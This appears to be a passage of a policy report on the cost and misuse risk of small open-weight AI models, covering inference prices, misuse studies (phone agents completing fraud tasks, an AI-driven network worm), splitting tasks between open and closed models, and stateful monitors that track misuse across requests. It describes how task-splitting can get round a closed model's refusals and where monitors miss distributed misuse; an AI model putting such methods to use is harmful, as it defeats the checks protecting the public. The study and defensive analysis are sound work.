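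Smaller models are faster. The table shows speeds measured in 2026 for a single request and, where available, the combined speed of 16 simultaneous requests. The figures for the L4, a data-center card, come from *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026), those for the RTX 5070 from *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), and those for the Apple computer from *SiliconBench* (2026). All the models have open weights, and E4B models have about 4 billion effective parameters.

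| Model | Hardware | One request (tokens per second) | Sixteen requests (combined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | RTX 5090 | 52 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | Four L4 cards | 38 | 279 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Four L4 cards | 76 | 534 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Four L4 cards | 106 | 858 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | RTX 5070 | 226 | – |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B | RTX 5070 | 273 | – |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Apple M5 Pro | About 24 | 152 |

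The RTX 5070 tests used speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. Hessling could not get this to work with the 27-billion-parameter model. Nvidia says software changes alone raised the throughput of the same model on an RTX 5090 by up to 50%, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Local AI Gets Up to 1.9x Faster*.

### Reused text, batching and rented cards

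The 23-day figure applies if the model writes all 100 million tokens, but an agent's token budget also counts the text it reads. At every step of the loop, the model receives the task and the earlier steps again, so most of the tokens are text it has already read. In Hessling's test, the model read about 100 times faster than it wrote, and started answering a prompt of about 8,000 tokens after 1.5 seconds. When the next question used the same text, the software reused its cached work and the answer started after 0.33 seconds.

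Suppose an agent takes 5,000 steps with an average of 20,000 tokens in context at each step, for a total of 100 million. If it writes 200 tokens and reads 400 new ones at each step, it writes a million tokens in total, which takes 5.6 hours. The reading and the short delay at each step add about half an hour. On these assumptions, the run takes about six hours, plus the time spent running tools, and costs a little over $1.

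This estimate depends on the cache. In Jain's logs of coding sessions, mostly with a 26-billion-parameter open-weight Gemma model, the median wait for the first token was 2.8 seconds when the software could reuse most of the text and 69.4 seconds when it could not. The sessions were ordinary work, not a controlled comparison, so other differences may have contributed to the gap.

Batching, or running several requests together, raises throughput. To generate one token, the card has to fetch all the active weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. In a batch, it can use the same weights for every request. For Gemma 4 31B, running 16 requests together produced about seven times as many tokens per second as running one, although each request ran at about half speed. If the 27-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090 gained as much, it would generate 100 million tokens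 in a little over three days.

Long texts reduce the gain from running requests in parallel, because each request needs its own cache. When Nguyen ran eight requests of about 8,000 tokens each on the 31-billion-parameter model, the combined speed fell to 25 tokens a second, slower than a single request. Nguyen suspects that the caches no longer fitted in memory and the server had to process the texts again. On the Apple computer, 16 parallel requests raised throughput 6.3 times for chat but only 3 times for agent work.

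The cost of running a small model varies widely with the workload. Knoop and Holtmann ran Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on an RTX 5090. Electricity cost 0.15 cents per million tokens with many short requests at once, 2.9 cents with 8,000-token prompts, and 13.8 cents with 32,000-token prompts.

Renting more cards shortens the wait without changing the number of card-hours. A hundred RTX 5090s could generate 100 million tokens in 5.6 hours, instead of the 23 days one card would take. At an assumed 50 cents per card-hour, the rent would be about $280 either way. But batching and extra cards speed up only work that can run in parallel, such as separate attempts or separate targets. They don't speed up a single chain of reasoning, because each token depends on the ones before it.

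In Nguyen's tests, Gemma 4 E4B completed about 250 attempts an hour at repairing real software on one RTX 5090, running eight at a time, and about one in five succeeded. At 19 cents an hour, that is less than half a cent per success. The cost varies widely between tasks, however. In eight attempts at each of 128 tasks, the model solved 10 tasks every time, which makes their measured cost per success very low. It never solved 83 of the others, so the tests set no upper limit on what a success would cost there.

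### Hosted prices

A user can also pay a company to run an open-weight model. AISI compared the advertised prices of the models in its July 2026 cybersecurity tests, but neither of the open-weight models is small.

| Model | Weights | 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Closed | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 |

For Opus 4.5, this comes to 85 cents per million tokens. Knoop and Holtmann list its price as $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, so most of the tokens must have been reused text, which providers bill at a discount.

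AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. This is the most favorable comparison for the cheaper models because it leaves out every task they sometimes failed. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed from these prices.

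A hosted run of a very large open-weight model costs $1.19, about as much as running a 27-billion-parameter model at home for six hours, as calculated above. Providers can keep prices low partly because they batch requests from many customers. Knoop and Holtmann calculate that an RTX 5090 processing 30 million tokens a day would take 292 days to pay for itself compared with GPT-5 nano, a cheap closed model, at January 2026 prices. At a million tokens a day, it would take 24 years.

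Price alone is therefore a weak reason to run a small model at home. Privacy is a stronger reason, both for legitimate users with confidential data and for people planning misuse. A hosting company can log requests, refuse them and close accounts, whereas nobody else can see what a model does on a user's own graphics card.

### How far home hardware trails the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months for models that run on home graphics cards, but the real lag may be somewhat longer if those models were tuned to the benchmarks. The lag also depends on the measure. In Epoch AI's data, gpt-oss-20b scored 62% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, the same score as OpenAI's closed o1-mini 11 months earlier. On LMArena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, gpt-oss-20b rated slightly below the version of GPT-4o released 15 months earlier.

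Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject up to the end of October 2026, has no newer figure for home graphics cards, but it has newer figures for the best open-weight models of any size. These models trailed closed models by an average of four months in general ability in the first part of 2026, and by six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. Small models presumably trail by more, but these figures do not show by how much.

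### Misuse studies with models on one card

Three studies from 2026 tested misuse with models that run on a single graphics card, though one of them needed a data-center card.

*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate ordinary phone apps. On a real phone, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, completed 39 of 50 misuse tasks and refused none. It took an average of 58 seconds per task, compared with 78 for a person. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, took 44 seconds per task, but the researchers tested its success only on recorded screens, where it completed a third of 144 tasks. Both models fit on an RTX 4090. At 19 cents an hour for the card, a 58-second task costs about 0.3 cents, compared with 4 to 22 cents for the closed models in the study.

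Sun and colleagues conclude that small agents may already meet the practical conditions for automated misuse at scale. Their evidence is good for the individual tasks but weaker for the scale. Reviewers approved every action except the final harmful one, which they blocked, so the study could not measure how often platforms would have removed a post or closed an account. The study also counted bulk-activity tasks as complete after two actions.

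In cybersecurity, small models have done much worse. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on 55 tasks, using an isolated machine built to be easy to attack. The model completed six tasks, or 10.9%. Even this figure may overstate the model's contribution, because software had already ranked the possible targets and the paper did not test whether that software would have succeeded without the model. Published guides to the same test machine may also have been in the model's training data.

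You et al. argue that a one-in-ten success rate is still dangerous when repeating an attempt costs almost nothing. But in all three of their runs, the model succeeded on the same two services and failed on all the others, so repeating the attack on the same machine would probably have achieved little. Attacking many machines would be more useful, because some might have one of the few weaknesses the model can exploit.

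*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) studied a self-spreading attack in an isolated network of 33 machines. In 15 seven-day trials, the attack spread to an average of 61.8% of the machines. It used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, and the researchers attribute the model's success to a scaffold that supplied information it lacked. Individual attempts often failed, but the system kept trying until some succeeded.

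The model in this study needed a data-center card with 80 gigabytes of memory, so it does not count as small here. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none ran active defenses. The researchers point out that such an attack would run on stolen computers, so each new infection would cost the attacker nothing. That removes r from the formula, but the attacker could still be discovered. You et al. note that running a model on a victim's machine would be far more conspicuous than running the software around it.

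### Which misuse becomes cheaper

Cheap inference helps most when there are many targets, failures have few consequences, and a non-expert can tell whether an attempt succeeded. This is true of fraudulent messages, fake reviews, and attempts to break into large numbers of poorly protected computers. The person responsible doesn't need any particular attempt to work, and can keep the budget for each attempt small to get the lowest cost per success. In the phone study, most of the agents did best on fraud tasks, many of which consist of ordinary actions such as sending a message.

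Even in fraud, computing may be a small part of the cost. Suppose a new account costs $1 and the platform closes it after 20 actions. Each action then costs 5 cents for the account and about 0.3 cents for the model. Fraud also takes work after the first reply, including handling the money.

A larger budget helps much less in attacks that allow only one attempt or in which a failure can alert the target. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a chance q of being noticed and ending the attack. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of eventually succeeding is p / (p + (1 − p) × q). Here a better model helps far more than a larger budget. If q is 50%, a model with a 10% success rate per attempt eventually succeeds 18% of the time, while one with a 60% rate succeeds 75% of the time.

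Cheap tokens also make little difference when the difficult steps are physical. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and could test a model's suggestions only through slow, expensive experiments. A model could reduce the amount of skilled work needed for planning, but thousands of extra answers would mostly mean more suggestions to check.

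Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model, used published Firefox security fixes to create working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. That is far more than a fake review costs, but probably much less than a specialist would charge. Because GLM-5.3 is a large model, this result is not evidence that a small model could do the same.

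### The same prices for defenders

Defenders pay the same low prices, but they can test their own systems as often as they like without fear of being caught, so the d × L term in the formula disappears. They also have the source code and often a test suite. A company can run a small model over all its software every night and pay only for computing and checking when an attempt fails.

Checking is often the larger expense. In the phone study, an open-weight model with 0.8 billion parameters identified all 144 misuse requests but also flagged 11% of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 were misuse, a service using this detector would get about 111 false alarms for each real case and would need a second, more careful check before acting on flagged requests. The detector also doesn't cover people who run their own copy of an agent.

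Defenders can also make attempts more expensive. In tests by You and colleagues, the model repeated failed commands and used tools that did not suit the target, and simple software could detect both. An attacker who makes many clumsy attempts gives monitoring systems many chances to detect them. Limiting new accounts and closing accounts faster also raises the cost of each attempt, whatever model the attacker uses.

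Defenders who can use the best closed models have a head start, since AISI found that open-weight models reached similar cybersecurity results four to seven months later. But finding a weakness early helps only if somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Schools, small businesses and local governments often lack the staff for this, so they are likely to suffer much of the harm from cheap, unreliable attacks.

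## Combining a small open model with a closed frontier model

A user who runs a small model locally can also pay for access to a closed frontier model and use both on the same task. This helps when the small model isn't capable enough for some parts of the task and the closed model would refuse or isn't allowed to do the rest. Suppose a clinic may not send patient records to an outside company, and its local model can't write a reliable program to analyze them. A frontier model can write the program using made-up records, and the local model can then run it on the real ones and draft the report.

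Dividing a task between the two models also matters for misuse, because a closed frontier model may refuse a harmful request it could fulfil, while a small open-weight model may comply but lack the ability. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) found that combinations of individually safe models enabled misuse at much higher rates than either model alone.

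### A frontier model with small assistants

In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) built a scaffold in which a frontier model leads every task and delegates routine work to a small model. In programming, the frontier model writes a short brief that asks the small model, for example, to find the code behind a bug or run the tests. The small model carries out the brief in its own loop of tool calls and returns a report. The frontier model reads the report, makes the main changes to the code and submits the result.

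The lead model was GPT-6.1-Sol, a closed OpenAI model of undisclosed size. The assistants were the open-weight models Qwen3.8-27B, which at 8 bits needs a workstation graphics card, and MiniCPM5-2B, which fits on a laptop. On 175 programming tasks from three benchmarks, Sol solved 138 on its own, 138 with Qwen and 139 with MiniCPM. On the longest tasks, from the DeepSWE benchmark, the average charge for Sol fell from $2.11 per task to about $0.70 with either assistant. Renting Qwen from a hosting company would add about 10 cents per task. On 694 search questions, Sol answered 663 correctly both with and without Qwen, and cost 59% less with it.

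Neither assistant could have replaced Sol. On 30 DeepSWE tasks, Qwen solved five by itself and MiniCPM none. Sol also needed a short instruction to delegate investigation and testing, write the code itself, and check any reported fact that a fix depended on. The table shows the instruction's effect on 50 DeepSWE tasks, with costs relative to Sol working alone without it.

| Model running the subtasks | Solved without the instruction | Frontier cost | Solved with the instruction | Frontier cost |
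|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 29 | 100% | 34 | 60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 55% | 29 | 33% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 22 | 51% | 30 | 34% |

The claim that delegation doesn't lower performance depends on the comparison. Sol with a small assistant did as well as Sol without the instruction to delegate. But when Sol received the same instruction and ran the subtasks itself, it solved four or five more tasks than with either assistant. That difference could be chance, but 50 tasks are too few to rule out a real loss. Delegating to Qwen also increased the median time for a DeepSWE task from 25 minutes to 38.

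The savings depend on how much work the lead model delegates. Sol normally delegates many subtasks to copies of itself, which account for 53% of its cost, and small models can take over most of that work. Claude Opus 5.5, another closed model, plans more before it acts and has less work to delegate, so its cost fell only to 69% of its original level.

In this arrangement, the small model passes information to the frontier model but does not gain ability from it. Sol still does the hard parts, which is probably why a model with 2 billion parameters was about as useful as one with 27 billion. Delegent is therefore good evidence that two models can divide a task, but not that a small model becomes more capable.

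### Delegating the hard part

Delegation works much worse when the small model has to write the code. In a second set of trials, Jain gave Claude Opus 5.5 15 small programming projects, with three attempts at each. Opus passed the hidden tests in all 45 sessions when it wrote the code itself. When it had to delegate the writing to Nemotron Cascade 2, an open-weight model with about 30 billion parameters (3 billion active), it passed in 12. With an open-weight Qwen3-Coder model of similar size, it passed in none. Opus cost 8.6 times as much per success with Nemotron as it did alone.

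Some of these failures occurred because the software connecting the models rejected any program that changed the name of a function's input, even by dropping an underscore. Jain later tested 36 programs that had failed only for this reason, and 19 worked. The small models also had only one attempt and two minutes per task, so the results probably understate what they could contribute.

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast using only closed models. The models had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy whose code they could not see. A strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, led cheaper assistants from the same family. When the assistants only explored how the program behaved, the team achieved 47.5% of an all-Sol team's improvement for 13.9% of the added cost. When the assistants wrote the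 code, the team did worse than Sol alone.

Training can make a small model better at carrying out subtasks for a stronger one. *Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, 2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on selected examples of search work, matched a frontier model in this role and used 37% fewer tokens. The paper recommends having the stronger model delegate and small models carry out the subtasks.

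### Ability passed on as code or advice

A stronger model can also help a weaker one by writing its scaffold in advance. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave various models instructions, 195 sample questions with answers, and a way to call the weaker model. Each model wrote a scaffold, tested it on the samples and revised it. The researchers then ran each finished scaffold on 3,900 questions that test reasoning about what other people believe and want.

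The weaker model was GPT-5.4-mini, a closed model of undisclosed size. Its mean accuracy rose from 0.488 without a scaffold to 0.763 across 57 runs with one. Every scaffold helped, and the best reached 0.912. The stronger GPT-5.4 scored 0.619 without a scaffold.

Much of the transferred ability took the form of ordinary program code. Many scaffolds answered some questions by fixed rules, without calling the weaker model, and those that did so more often tended to score higher. The best scaffold answered 86% of the questions this way. Another, written by Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.879 with almost no contribution from the weaker model, because it answered practically all the questions by rule. Rules worked because many of the questions follow regular patterns. On the most regular of the four tests, rules answered an average of about 94% of the questions, compared with only 36% on the test based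 on free dialogue.

Using a stronger model to build the scaffold explains only part of the gain, because GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy still rose by 0.17 to 0.22 when it wrote its own. Its starting score was unusually low. On the two tests with two possible answers, it scored 50% and 41% without a scaffold, no better than guessing, so some of the improvement may come from clearer prompts and properly formatted answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a closed model that started at 0.761, gained only 0.110, and scaffolds often made it worse on tests where it already did well.

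Qian and colleagues did not test a small open-weight model as the weaker partner, so it is unknown how much one would gain. But rules that answer questions without a model would work equally well alongside any model, and the strong model is needed only once, to write the rules.

When a task is too irregular for fixed rules, a stronger model can advise a weaker one along the way. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), a cheaper closed model does the work and consults Claude Opus 4.6 when it gets stuck. The advice is usually 400 to 700 tokens long. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, it more than doubled Claude Haiku 4.5's score, from 19.7% to 41.2%. Sonnet 4.6, which is between Haiku and Opus in strength, scored about 58% on its own, so the advice did not fully make up for Haiku's weakness in the rest of the work.

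### Monitoring requests over time

The provider of a closed model can see every request to it, but an ordinary safety filter checks each request or conversation separately, so it can miss misuse that is visible only across several of them. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) introduced a test called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses and used it to study a filter that assesses each user across requests. The filter scores each of a user's requests for harmfulness and stores up to 30 of the most suspicious, however old they are. When a new request arrives, another model reads the stored ones together and decides whether to block the user.

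The researchers measured how often a filter ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, a figure known as AUC. Guessing gives 0.5. When the judge was Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, the AUC rose from 0.71 for judging single requests to 0.86 for judging users. With a specially trained open-weight judge of 8 billion parameters, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. False alarms became much more common when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's history. The method also depends on the provider being able to trace all of a person's requests to one account.

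*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes keeping an inventory of what each user has obtained. Experts list the components that a particular kind of harm requires. After every session, software adds any listed components the user received to the inventory and never removes them. If a list has eight components and the threshold is 75%, the system flags the user at the sixth, whether that takes a day or a year. Harmless sessions add nothing to the inventory, so they can't weaken the evidence. The method covers only harms that experts have already described, and a computer security teacher might collect the same components for legitimate reasons. Isak and Dressman leave activity spread over several accounts to future work.

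*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), addresses that case for accounts at a single provider. Their monitor groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive. Once a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reviews it as a whole. In simulated traffic with 10 harmless conversations per harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of misuse campaigns, compared with 75% for a standard monitor with a similar rate of false alarms. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, it caught 65.8% and the standard monitor caught 55%.

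In the second test, both monitors wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would refuse 14,700 of them. Misuse is probably much rarer in real traffic than in these tests, and the new monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The researchers write that the new monitor does not solve the problem.

A monitor also has to raise the alarm late enough to avoid interrupting harmless work and early enough to prevent damage. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor setups on about 6,200 agent transcripts, many of them partly simulated. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 at distinguishing misuse spread over a conversation from harmless work. But none of the monitors was good at raising its first alarm after the agent had committed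 to something harmful and before it had finished.

A provider cannot see the requests a user sends to other companies, or the part of a task that a small model does on the user's own computer. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026) argues that linking sessions still makes misuse more expensive.

### When a combination helps

If the small model has to assemble the result, its ability limits what the pair can do. Let a be the chance that the closed model gets all its parts right, and b the chance that the small model then puts them together correctly. The pair succeeds with probability a × b, so if b is 20%, it succeeds at most 20% of the time, however good the closed model is.

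Delegent avoids this limit because the frontier model assembles the result, which works for ordinary tasks, where the frontier model can be given the goal. In misuse, a frontier model given the goal would often refuse, so the small model would usually have to lead. The results of Cai and Anthropic suggest that leading is what small models do worst. Jones and colleagues found that a weaker model can still lead on some tasks, but their finding is weak evidence about long tasks. Delegent's savings therefore don't measure how much combining a small model with a frontier model would help with misuse.

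Dividing a task also has drawbacks. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that when a closed model was willing to answer a question directly, splitting the question up gave worse results than asking it whole. In Samway and colleagues' tests, adding more assistants to write code gave the lead more files to fit together, and the benefit leveled off beyond four assistants. The best way to divide the work also varied, and delegating the writing helped more than delegating the planning when a task came with an outline of the finished program.

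The closed model matters less when someone can run or rent an open-weight model that handles the hard parts, because the closed model's safeguards no longer limit them. Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses filtered 4,800 candidate questions for ones that closed models refuse and weak models get wrong, and only about 1% passed all the filters. One filter required several strong models to agree on the answer, including DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. So a large open-weight model had given the accepted answer to every question in the final set without help from a closed one.

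Combinations should matter most for tasks that closed models can do but the best open-weight models can't yet. They may also matter to people who have only a small model and can't easily use a large open one.

### Testing models together

MiniCPM5-2B solved no DeepSWE tasks on its own, but it helped cut a frontier model's cost by two-thirds when used as an assistant. Testing the small model by itself would not have revealed this use. Jones and colleagues recommend that red-teaming, in which testers try to bring out harmful behavior, cover more than single models.

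Before releasing a small model, a developer could test it alone, and then together with a current closed model that has its usual safeguards switched on. The developer could then repeat the combined test with an older small model in place of the new one. The difference between the two combined results is an estimate of what the release would add for people who already have access to an older small model and the closed one.

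That difference may be small if the new model only does delegated work. In Delegent, replacing a 27-billion-parameter model with a 2-billion-parameter one changed the number of solved DeepSWE tasks by only one. If the small model has to lead, its ability matters much more, and a better one could make previously failing combinations work.

Developers can't test every pair of open and closed models, and a new closed model can change what all existing small models can help to do. The closed model's developer is in a better position to test new combinations and act on the results because, unlike the small models' developers, it can still change its model's safeguards.

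## The argument that risk depends on more than the weights

Testing a small model by itself can miss dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. If users can add compute, tools and training to a model, its score without these additions may be a poor guide to the harm it makes possible. Effective risk is the risk a released model poses with all the additions of this kind that its users can supply.

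### Measured capability, absolute risk and marginal risk

Measured capability is a model's score under a particular test procedure. Risk also depends on how many people try to cause harm, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. Absolute risk is all the harm people are likely to cause with a model. Marginal risk is how much the model's release changes total harm, given the models and tools people already have, and it can be negative if the release prevents more harm than it causes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that assessors should judge openness by marginal risk.

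A model's absolute risk can differ widely from the marginal risk of releasing it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it tested the model on practical knowledge of laboratory biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that the top models on the test came within five points of an estimate for human experts. The score is worrying in absolute terms, but other open-weight models already scored about as well, so the release added much less risk than the score suggests. OpenAI still concluded that the release could add some biological risk.

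Effective risk can be absolute or marginal. Let R(M, E) be the expected harm when people can use a set of models M with equipment E, meaning compute, tools and further training. The marginal risk of releasing a new model m is then

R(M + m, E) − R(M, E).

The same E appears in both terms, because people can equip the old models too. The invented success rates below show why this matters.

| Model | Without equipment | With equipment |
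|---|---|---|
| New small model | 2% | 20% |
| Best existing alternative, case A | 1% | 18% |
| Best existing alternative, case B | 1% | 8% |

Without equipment, the new model leads by one point in both cases. With equipment, it leads by two points in case A and 12 in case B. Comparing the equipped new model with the unequipped old one would show a 19-point lead in both cases, which exaggerates what the release adds. If the old model gained more from the equipment than the new one, the lead would shrink. Comparing the models without equipment can therefore understate or overstate what the release adds.

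The alternative an open model is compared with matters as much. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) allows comparison with the present situation or with a hypothetical one, such as offering the same model only as an online service. The second comparison must account for the times when an online service's safeguards fail. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes this method in six steps: specify the threat, assess the existing risk, assess the existing defenses, present evidence of the marginal risk, judge how hard it would be to defend against, and state the uncertainties. *On the Societal Impact* applied the method to earlier studies of open models and often found the evidence lacking. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports little improvement since then, finding that most evaluations still don't compare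 models systematically with such baselines.

Assessments of marginal risk can also miss cumulative increases. If each of ten releases raises the success rate on a harmful task by two percentage points over the one before, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though the total increase is 20 points. Also comparing each release with what was available at a fixed earlier date would reveal the total.

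### The four premises

The argument about small models runs as follows:

1. Success on harmful tasks depends on inference compute and tools as well as on the weights.
2. After release, users can supply both without anyone seeing.
3. Some people who would do harm can afford them and have the skill to use them.
4. The equipped small model adds to what these people already have.

Therefore, a judgment based on the weights alone, or on their size, can be too low.

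Some practitioners already take a similar view. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation can understate cyber risk, and that assessors should evaluate each model together with its scaffold, tools and autonomy. Booz Allen is a consulting firm with a commercial interest in such warnings, but it is hard to deny that isolated tests can understate risk. The disagreement is over how often they do so for small models, and by how much.

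### The ceiling set by the weights

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for the first premise. It examines how far an attacker could improve Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with eight hours on one data-center graphics card and no help from a stronger model or outside knowledge. This open-weight model has 32 billion parameters and fits on a home graphics card when compressed. The paper considers repeated attempts, longer runs, revised prompts, training on the model's own successes, and a scaffold revised by the model itself. On 36 security exercises from a contest for high-school students, this budget raised the success rate by more than 40%.

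That figure is relative, so it could mean a rise from 50% to 70% or from 5% to 7%. The exercises were also fairly easy, and software could immediately check whether an attempt had succeeded. Still, the budget was tiny, at $24 if the card rents for an assumed $3 an hour. Wei and colleagues also distinguish compute spent on one task from compute spent beforehand on improving the model or its scaffold. An attacker has to pay for repeated attempts on every new target, but can reuse a better scaffold or better weights.

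One objection is that a model's weights limit its capability, and more inference compute can't overcome that limit. The dangerous tasks that worry people most are often long and difficult, and small models have done badly on such tasks.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that testing the bare model reveals the most it can do. A few failed attempts can't show whether a model will never succeed or will succeed once in a thousand tries. McFadyen and colleagues point out that if a score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the test has measured only part of what the model can do. Anyone who has the weights can also make the model more capable by training it further, as Ficek and colleagues did with a 30-billion-parameter model.

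So the first premise holds, but its importance depends on the task. Added compute and tools can let the model complete a task that is just beyond its reach in one attempt. If the task is far beyond its reach, the bare model's low score correctly indicates that it would fail even with that help.

### Who could watch the compute

Users need a lot of compute to raise a model's capability substantially, and most people who need that much buy it from someone else. A cloud company could check who its customers are and look for signs of misuse. If it did this well, the second premise would fail for the uses that need the most compute.

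Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects customer checks, data-center monitoring and export controls on chips to do less to limit the spread of AI abilities as more of AI's performance comes from inference. Training a leading model requires many chips working closely together in one place. Inference can run in many places, and many more companies can supply it.

The objection is weakest for small models. A home graphics card can process the 100 million tokens of AISI's longest cybersecurity runs within a few weeks at most, with no provider involved. Even an attacker who rents hardware may not stand out, since many students and small companies run jobs similar to the eight hours on one card budgeted in Wei and colleagues' study. A firm that rents out a bare machine also sees much less than one that runs the model for its customers, because it doesn't handle their requests.

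Monitoring could still catch someone who needs hundreds of cards at once. It could also catch suspicious activity on the targeted systems, such as a burst of new accounts or repeated failed logins, whatever hardware the attacker used. "Unseen" in the second premise therefore applies to preparing an attack much more than to carrying it out.

### Who has the money and the skill

Assessors often ask whether "a malicious actor" could misuse a model, without saying who that is. Zhang proposes describing such actors by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and the time they are willing to spend. Separating these is useful here because added compute requires money or time, while a good scaffold requires technical skill.

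Lack of money seldom stops attackers. Wei and colleagues note that ransomware victims alone pay over a billion dollars a year, so criminals have reason to spend heavily on compute. The skill to build a good scaffold is scarcer, as Jain's months of work on setups for coding tools suggest. Anyone who can build an effective scaffold for attacks may also be able to carry out the attacks without a small model's help.

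But only one person has to build it, and others can then copy it, just as they can copy AISLE's scanner or Raoof and colleagues' training data. Criminals share methods too. A security consultant quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around the safeguards of GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model. These discussions are evidence of interest and shared know-how, but not of successful attacks.

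A copied scaffold supplies technical skill and whatever knowledge of the field its author wrote into it, but not a laboratory, a way to launder money or reliable accomplices. The third premise is therefore strong for fraud and for attacks on poorly protected computers, which require few of these other resources, but much weaker for biological weapons.

### Stronger open models and the reasons to use a small one

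The objection to the fourth premise is the hardest to answer. People who want to misuse an open-weight model can download far stronger ones than any that fit on a home graphics card, and those stronger models are not far behind the best closed models.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model trailed the leading model of any kind by an average of four months from January to May 2026. It compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model so far and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. If the open model had to have the higher estimated score, the gap would be six months. Epoch AI adds that even this may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release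 their strongest models.

Other estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from about three to ten months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity. AISI's estimate in July was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

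Small open-weight models trail the frontier by more than large ones do. In Epoch AI's table, the hosted version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 35 billion parameters (3 billion active) scored 144.9 in February 2026. A model of that size fits on a home graphics card. Kimi K2.5, a much larger open-weight model released a month earlier, scored 148.2, and Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month as the small model, scored 156.6. OpenAI's closed o3 had already scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the small model was at least ten months behind the frontier. This estimate is rough because the small model's score has a margin of error of several points each way.

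For some kinds of harm, the large open models are close to the frontier. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, higher than the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its developer, Z.ai, held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards but has since released them. A skilled attacker who can run GLM-5.3 has little reason to use a much smaller model.

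There are four possible reasons to use a small model anyway:

- **Offline use.** A small model works without a network connection or an account, so no company can cut it off. A large open model can also run offline, but only on much more expensive equipment.
- **Hardware limits.** At 4 bits, the weights of a 748-billion-parameter model take about 400 gigabytes, which requires six data-center cards with 80 gigabytes each. At an assumed $3 per card-hour, renting them costs $18 an hour, about a hundred times the cost of running a home card.
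- **Secrecy.** A company that hosts a large model can read its customers' requests. A user who rents bare machines avoids this, but leaves a payment record.
- **Volume.** For simple tasks such as sending fraudulent messages, a larger model may do no better, so the cheapest one that works is the natural choice.

These reasons matter most to people with little money. Eighteen dollars an hour would not deter a ransomware gang, and the larger machine can also serve many requests at once. For well-funded groups, the fourth premise is usually false, because they can run a stronger open model in private.

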